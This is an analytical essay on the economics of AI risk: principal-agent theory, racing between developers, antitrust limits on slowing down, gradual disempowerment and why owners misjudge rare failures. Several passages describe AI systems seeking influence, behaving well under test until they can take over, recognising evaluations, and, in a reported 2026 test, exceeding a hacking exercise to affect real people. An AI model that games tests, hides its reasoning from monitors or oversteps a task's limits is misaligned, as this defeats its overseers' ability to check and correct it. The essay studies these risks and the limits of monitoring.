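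OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found Signal chats set to delete messages automatically.

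The researchers deny sharing confidential information. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to it for recruiting, and says the IT department did not remove that access when she asked.

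In a joint letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. An OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives then asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal.

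OpenAI has published no evidence to let outsiders decide between these accounts. It has reason to protect its designs, and a few weeks earlier police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Deleted messages also make it harder to check what anyone shared. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who do not know the reasons may decide that talking to auditors is risky. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If staff also become reluctant to talk, directors and shareholders may learn less too.

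### The AI system as the agent

An AI system that carries out tasks is also an agent, and the people it works for cannot see everything it does. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways this could go badly even if AI improves gradually.

In the first, which resembles the engineer's bonus, AI is better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as sales or the number of complaints to the police, than goals such as customers' welfare or real safety. As systems become more capable, they find more ways to improve the measured number without producing what people wanted. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence, because such systems do well on whatever test people set. They behave well until enough of them could fail at once that people could not recover.

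Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about agents. He took Christiano to mean that agency rents, the gains an agent makes beyond its normal pay, would grow so large that people ended up worse off than without AI. Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people would lose more to rents but also gain more from the work. Economists have found that agents are harder to control when their actions are hidden, when results are noisy, when agents are unlike one another and when they can easily coordinate, but not that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are usually modest.

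Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off. As in his 2017 post, he puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be different.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put this objection to Christiano while writing their essay on principal-agent research. Christiano answered that his scenario does not need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would let AI systems accumulate wealth and influence, and the main damage would come later, when they used them. Carlier and Davidson compare this to a worker who saves part of an inflated salary, buys a gun and shoots the employer. Agency theory measures the rents an agent collects, such as the inflated salary, but not the harm the agent later uses them to do.

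Hanson and Christiano could both be right about rents. Suppose AI systems manage all human wealth, keep 1 per cent of it each year as rents, and save what they keep. All wealth grows by 10 per cent a year. After 69 years people own only half of everything, but they are about 360 times as rich as at the start. If rents are 4 per cent, people's share falls to half in 17 years, when they are about two and a half times as rich. Hanson would point to the growth in human wealth, and Christiano would ask what the AI systems might do with the other half. This example assumes that AI systems can keep what they gain. At present people own them and can usually switch them off, so most of the gains go to the owners.

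Carlier and Davidson conclude that existing agency theory does not refute Christiano's scenario and provides little evidence about it. The theory's results depend heavily on the details of each model. Despite a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the person in charge reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that this person knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot show whether an AI system might do something disastrous that nobody had thought of. Hanson answered that people could make the same complaint about any theory, and that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do. He also pointed out that his claim was about the burden of proof, and that he had not said the research ruled out Christiano's scenario.

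The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection, that agency theory assumes a court or some other authority can enforce contracts. An employer can sue a dishonest manager or call the police, but these threats might not work against very capable AI systems. Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other AI systems help to enforce the rules. They add that people would stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. But people would have to notice the problem while they could still stop, and whoever made the decision would have to be someone who would lose by carrying on. A manager with the 10 per cent bonus in the earlier example might prefer to keep the system running.

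## Competition between developers

Even a manager who owned the whole company and would bear all the losses from an accident might take less care if a rival could reach the market first.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 million to the winner. Each firm can work carefully, with a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident, or fast, with a 5 per cent chance. These chances are the same whether or not the firm wins the market. An accident costs the firm responsible $100 million and harms nobody else. Two firms working at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a fast firm beats a careful one 60 per cent of the time. The table shows a firm's expected earnings, in millions of dollars, after subtracting its expected accident loss.

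| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| Firm is fast | 55 | 45 |

A firm earns $5.5 million more by working fast than by taking care, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore work fast and earn $45 million each, although they would earn $49.5 million each if both took care. A firm with no rival would be certain to win the market, so it would take care and earn $99.5 million instead of the $95 million it would earn by working fast.

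Choosing speed over care raises a firm's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth $10 million, but adds $4.5 million to its expected accident loss. Care becomes the better choice only if an accident costs the firm more than about $222 million, or 2.2 times the prize. The $10 million comes entirely from the other firm, so it adds nothing to their combined earnings. The example leaves out any benefit customers might get from having the product sooner.

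Liability can stop this race if accidents also hurt outsiders. If an accident cost other people $900 million and the firm had to pay them, working fast would add $45 million to its expected loss and win it only $10 million. But the loss needed to deter a firm grows with the prize, and no firm can lose more than it has. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that winner-take-all races may distort the market in ways that liability does not fully correct.

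Firms that compete for a new market every year might keep each other careful. Suppose each of two firms takes care until the other cuts corners, then cuts corners itself from then on. If cutting corners gains a firm $5.5 million this year but loses it $4.5 million in every later year, both stay careful as long as they value next year's profits at 55 per cent or more of this year's. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and both expect further races. A firm that thinks the first very capable AI will win the whole market doesn't expect further races, so the threat of later losses won't keep it careful.

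### More teams and more information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analysed a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures how much the team minds losing, and 0 if there is a disaster.

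Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. A team in a larger field is less likely to have won anyway, so taking risks lowers its expected payoff by less.

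The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about rivals makes this race more dangerous because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e measures how much teams mind losing, and takes full care only when its lead is at least e. Teams that mind losing less therefore take fewer risks. When five teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, halving e lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

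Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and when there are many teams, the most capable one is rarely weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. The model lets each team make only one decision, so no team can respond to a rival that takes fewer precautions.

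### Disasters that ruin every developer

In the two-firm example, one firm's accident does not harm its rival. If an accident would instead ruin both firms, each also has a reason to want the other to slow down, but neither considers the other's losses when choosing its own speed.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three developers in this position. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they all follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

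Gan's model separates the reasons for racing. At full speed, one more month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. Developers who were only impatient and ignored their rivals' losses would accept a delay even if it reduced the risk by less than a tenth as much. Competition for the prize has to explain the rest of the incentive to race. However, Gan chose the strength of that competition so that the developers in the model would race, and took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result therefore estimates how strong the competition would have to be to cause racing, and is not evidence that real developers feel it that strongly.

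Firms that can watch and respond to each other may restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end profits for both. They race when that risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

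Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, but by only 5 per cent if they did safety research. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms do better by slowing down together only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5 per cent a year. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same three outcomes at much higher levels of risk. When players must choose between always working safely and always cutting corners, only cutting corners is stable if its accident risk is below about 51 per cent, and only working safely is stable if that risk is above 92 per cent.

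Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues, who found it harmful in a race where each team chose its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to maintain when a firm can hide its newest models until release, because the firm can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Their result probably fits leading developers better, since these developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, unless one breakthrough would settle the race.

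### When competition raises safety

Competition raises safety when accidents make a firm less competitive. In Tsoy's model, they do this by raising the firm's costs. Customers have a similar effect if they can recognise safer products and prefer them. In the two-firm example, taking care is the better choice if speed raises a firm's chance of winning by less than 4.5 percentage points. Both firms would therefore take care if enough customers distrusted rushed products that a fast firm won only 54% of the time.

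Drug companies compete hard to be first but rarely skimp on testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a good record. Because regulators require trials, a drug company can't get ahead by skipping them. AI companies face few such rules, and their customers find safety hard to judge.

Developers also compete for staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and many care about safety, but Amodei has an obvious interest in making the claim and gives no figures. A rival can also copy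 a cheap practice to please recruits and still refuse an expensive delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers account for their competitors' behaviour in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. In its framework from the same year, Google DeepMind says that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

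Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clause like OpenAI's, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a rival had already created it. Anthropic made a deeper change in February 2026, when the third version of the policy dropped the original 2023 commitment to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

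Anthropic's reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same weakness may not help them much more. The reasoning is much less convincing for loss of control, because each company's system can fail separately. In the two-firm example, the chance of at least one accident is about 5.5 per cent when one firm is fast and the other careful, and 9.75 per cent when both are fast.

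A conditional promise can still be useful if it persuades a rival to stay careful, as in the yearly race. This works only if the rival wants the promise kept and can show that it is being careful itself. The clauses do not require anybody to check whether the rival is being careful.

### Calls for a slower pace

In 2026 developers began to ask openly for limits on their own speed. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the employees' July letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). The letter mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI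 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which need not slow it down. The two-firm example would lead us to expect this from a company that would like everyone to be careful but loses by being careful first. The evaluators could still make an agreement easier to reach, because rivals would have some way to check whether Anthropic was keeping to it.

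A shared limit on the pace of development would also make it harder for competitors to overtake the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed such a limit, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei may be sincere and still benefit, so the proposal is weak evidence about his motives. OpenAI did pause some training on its own in 2026, but only briefly and after its own accidents.

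On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster, though the audits may lead to more safety work.

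### The antitrust suit

In the two-firm example, an agreement to be careful would raise each firm's earnings from $45 million to $49.5 million, but competition law may forbid such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared.

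*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down alone. In the example, the company that slows down alone is the one that earns $39.5 million, so rivalry discourages this kind of slowdown most.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explained the legal problem before the suit. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look like one of these. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court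 rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because it endangered the public.

Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove an illegal agreement. Companies might reduce the risk if each signed a separate contract with the same independent auditor, who would tell them when to pause. But the risk would remain, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

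Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, and the subscribers may well lose. The suit can still discourage cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages, and even a company that wins faces years of litigation. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work need not wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), which also reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

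Competition authorities have good reasons to distrust such agreements. Developers who meet to agree on tests could also agree to delay cheaper products, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption and prefers official guidance on safety cooperation, or a law that requires developers to stop at defined levels of danger. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying such a law, but Felstead saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon.

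### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could also harm people even when every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, the institutions will need people less, and people will have less money and bargaining power to influence them.

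Suppose a firm saves $4 million by replacing a $10 million wage bill with AI that costs $6 million. If its former workers had spread their spending evenly over 1,000 firms, it loses only $10,000 of sales. Every other firm has the same incentive, and once they have all acted on it, most people have lost their wages, though no firm has lost control of its AI. A firm that kept its staff out of concern for society would have higher costs than its rivals and might not survive.

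Competition also pushes owners to let AI systems make decisions. An AI system may choose investments or suppliers faster and better than a manager who checks each choice, so Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies enriched by AI can lobby against rules that would protect those citizens.

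Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay comfortable on income from shares or public payments while their influence shrinks, or they might struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

An accident that harms outsiders more than the owner also challenges Hanson's argument, but this case is different because the owner profits from each step and has no loss to avoid. Hanson's second safeguard is that outsiders can respond through law, competition, norms and politics, but those responses depend on the influence that people would be losing.

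One objection is that the owners of AI systems are people. If they can still command their systems, power would be concentrated in a few hands, which would be bad for everyone else but would leave some humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI work may become too fast and too extensive for people to supervise closely, and that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. The first claim is plausible, but self-ownership would require laws or habits that do not yet exist, and owners would have a strong interest in opposing them.

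People might also be much better off with a small share of a far larger economy, as in the example of AI managers who slowly accumulate wealth. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility but still consider it an enormous loss if people can no longer direct society's resources. How bad that loss would be depends on whether people could keep their share without the power to defend it.

While people still have wages and political influence, they could also vote to tax AI or give everyone a share in it. Obedient AI systems might help them see the danger and organise. Oil-rich states offer a rough test of whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need, and the evidence is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to make states less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do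 Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials, so neither study covers a government that could replace these workers as well.

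## Failures that owners cannot see in advance

A firm that cuts corners to beat a rival may know what it is risking, but owners also run risks that they haven't noticed or that they greatly underestimate. The prospect of lost sales or a lawsuit does little to make owners careful about these risks, because they don't expect the failure that would lead to either.

### What a wrong estimate does to spending

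An owner who knows the true chance of failure, p(x), spends on precautions until −p′(x)L = 1. An owner who misjudges the danger relies on a believed chance, q(x), and spends until −q′(x)L = 1. Suppose the AI company in the running example thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size at every level of spending, so that q(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/2) while p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x/2). In the first two rows of the table, the company can lose only its own $100 million. In the last two, it must also compensate outsiders for losses of $900 million, and can afford to.

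| Company's stake | Its estimate of the risk | Spending on precaution | True chance of failure | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Correct | $3.22m | 2% | $23.22m |
| $100m | Ten times too low | Nothing | 10% | $100.00m |
| $1,000m | Correct | $7.82m | 0.2% | $9.82m |
| $1,000m | Ten times too low | $3.22m | 2% | $23.22m |

With $100 million at stake, the company expects the first dollar of precaution to save it only 50 cents, so it spends nothing. Full liability raises its spending to $3.22 million, but a well-informed company would spend that much if it bore only a tenth of the loss, so the mistake about the probability cancels the whole effect of the added liability.

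Under full liability, the mistake costs the company itself $13.40 million on average, so it would gain a great deal from an accurate estimate. But it thinks its total expected cost is only $5.22 million, so it sees little reason to pay for a better estimate.

An owner can also judge the faults that its tests reveal correctly but overlook others. If the system has a further 1 per cent chance of failing in a way that no test shows, the company with $1 billion at stake still spends $7.82 million. The true chance of failure is then about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, and more testing of the same kind would barely reduce it.

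### Why rare disasters look less likely than they are

A system with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. Most owners of such systems therefore have a clean record, which is weaker evidence of safety than they may think. Suppose an owner thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 20. After ten safe years, the probability of the higher risk should fall only from 50 to 38 per cent.

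Better evidence takes a very large number of trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, an owner needs to see the system complete about three million tasks in a row without a failure. Those tasks must also resemble the ones in which the system might fail.

Experiments suggest that people who learn about a risk from their own experience give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. When the researchers stated the odds, 64 per cent of people chose the certain loss. Only 28 per cent did when they had to learn the odds by trying each option as often as they liked. People usually stopped after a few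 tries, and many had rarely or never seen the large loss.

Justin Gallagher found something similar outside the laboratory in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014). After a flood, the number of households with flood insurance in American communities rose by about 9 per cent, then gradually fell back to its old level.

Large organisations can make the same mistake, even though they employ specialists and keep records. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA what they had thought the chance was of losing the shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. Before that flight, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, which had a 79 per cent chance of happening even if the engineers were right. By the end of the programme, it had lost two shuttles in 135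 flights. A replacement cost about $1.7 billion, so the expected loss of equipment was $17,000 a flight on the managers' estimate and $17 million on the engineers'.

Tests can add to false confidence if they cover only the use that the developer expects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give two examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then a prediction is useless. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected anyone to exchange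 more than a few messages with it.

### Whether working systems give enough warning

These mistakes appeared in use, and the owners could then correct them. Hanson expects owners to find and correct most AI control problems in the same way. He argues for waiting until there are working systems to study, and points out that somebody in 1500 could have done little to prepare for controlling the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late to act.

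Experience has partly supported him about timing. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (whether a system's aims match those its developer intended). Amodei compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought it was time to prepare, because AI had begun to help build its successors and agents had attacked targets that nobody had chosen.

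The entrepreneur Liron Shapira replied to Hanson in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He grants that people know too little about controlling AI, but he expects systems far more intelligent than any human team within a decade or two. If people cannot control the first of them, they may not get a second attempt. Hanson's comparison with 1500 omits this risk, since a badly run company in the twentieth century did not threaten everyone alive.

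In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains why ordinary testing might fail for AI. Car makers can crash test cars, and drivers can try a new model on quiet roads, where they will probably notice faulty steering before it kills many people. A capable AI system's most important behaviour may appear only when the stakes are high. Developers decide which systems to change, shut down or release, so a system with aims of its own could have a reason to behave well while they hold that power. They cannot safely test what it would do given a real chance to take that power from them.

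Karnofsky's closest example is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to use their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, but there is no equivalent test for an AI takeover.

Karnofsky also points out that if a developer changes its training and then sees fewer lies, it may have made the system more honest or better at lying. The system may also have learned to lie only when it is unlikely to be caught. Such a system would still be useful if people kept checking it.

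How much a developer learns from a passed test depends on how often a dangerous system would fail it. Suppose one system in ten has dangerous aims and safe systems always pass. If the tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous systems, one that passes has only a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous systems usually recognise a test and the tests catch only 10 per cent of them, a pass lowers the chance only from 10 to 9.1 per cent, though the developer would report a pass in either case.

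### The intelligence explosion

Hanson thinks the scenario in which testing fails completely requires too many unlikely things to happen together. A small team must find an improvement that makes its system far better than people at nearly everything, and must keep that improvement to itself while the system grows. The system must manage its own internal coordination, which gets harder for human organisations as they expand, and must follow its own plans instead of working as a tool. Its aims must differ sharply from its owner's even though it passed the usual tests. Finally, the owner must fail to notice the problem or fail to stop the system.

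Shapira thinks most of these conditions would follow from the first, because a system that intelligent could build its own economy, would find coordination easy by comparison, and would need only a small change to become an agent rather than a tool. The disagreement has a large effect on the estimate. If the scenario requires six independent conditions with even chances, its probability is less than 2 per cent. If the first condition has an even chance and makes each of the other five 90 per cent likely, the probability is about 30 per cent.

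They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Hanson bases his forecast of a decade-long transition on the rise of humans, farming and industry. Shapira answers that nobody would predict the effect of a very large nuclear bomb from the history of economic growth. They would ask how much energy it released and what that would destroy. Hanson replies in the comments that Shapira offers no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve, only the logical possibility of a disaster. Both criticisms are reasonable. Three past changes are very few to base a prediction on, and Shapira's reasoning about what a superintelligent system could do gives no estimate of how quickly one would arrive.

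Hanson's best reply is that a system becomes superintelligent only after it has grown far beyond its rivals, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

A commenter answered that ordinary ignorance could explain it, since nobody had a good way to measure the properties that might make a model dangerous, and companies had no automatic way to stop a training run when a measurement passed some limit. Many staff did not believe in sudden jumps and might not install an automatic stop. Even if a run stopped, managers might test the model, find nothing alarming and carry on. They might also worry that a rival would catch up. Another reply pointed out that companies watch their revenue closely and would soon notice unhappy customers. That should help owners notice bad service, but a system that behaved well until it could take over would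 not lose them any customers first.

Developers now test for dangerous abilities much more than they did in 2023, so this answer is somewhat weaker than it was. It still holds where developers cannot tell how much a passed test means.

### Gradual adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change, for reasons that do not depend on Hanson's economic history. They distinguish AI methods from the products built with them and from how people use those products. Methods may improve suddenly, but developing products and putting them to use can take decades. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. An AI system learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes.

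This slowness gives owners time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody gave a similar system control of a factory. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that better AI also helps people detect it. They also expect the market to reward control. Waymo was cautious and took the lead in self-driving cars, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and gave up their programmes.

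They admit exceptions. One company's agent might run on almost every consumer device, in which case its first failure could be catastrophic. People may also fail to connect a harm with the product that caused it, as has happened with social media. Unlike Hanson, they want regulation to cover such cases routinely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for hospitals and factories, which can refuse a system until it has a track record. It applies less well to the developers themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the danger comes from using AI rather than developing it, but several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests, which don't depend on a customer adopting the system. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's *An alignment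 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### What developers could detect in late 2026

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic estimated p(x) for its own most capable models. It thought these models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment running through all their behaviour. The limitations it listed for its argument include two of Karnofsky's concerns, that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

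Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger also notes that Anthropic had lowered a past rating of its protection against chemical and biological misuse after finding a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An owner can therefore be wrong about its own precautions as well as its models.

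In October, METR's researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, using the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

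If the models were safe mainly because they were weak, that protection will shrink as they improve. Anthropic would then depend on precautions whose effect neither it nor METR could measure well.

METR has also looked for signs that AI is speeding up the development of better AI, the feedback that an intelligence explosion would need. In June it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too few and too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, but METR (2026) judged the advance roughly in line with the existing trend. It thought the model probably could not reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks entirely by itself.

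By November METR was less sure how much margin remained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain how to interpret the data. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

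Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might reveal dangerous aims that tests miss. Researchers once hoped to understand models completely, but two leading teams have turned to more limited goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) explains the change at Google DeepMind. As an example of useful work, it cites Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to zero. The model might have become safe, or it might have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability to reduce that recognition during an audit before release.

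Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that developers may catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic now uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as part of its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

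### Sudden jumps and near misses

A near miss is an incident that did little or moderate harm but could have become a catastrophe. Owners who see one can correct their estimate of the risk before a catastrophe happens. Suppose one serious incident in 20 becomes a catastrophe. The owner then has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one near miss before the first catastrophe, and a 77 per cent chance of seeing at least five. These figures assume that the chance of catastrophe is the same for every incident. A system that avoided small failures until it could succeed in causing a large one might give no warning.

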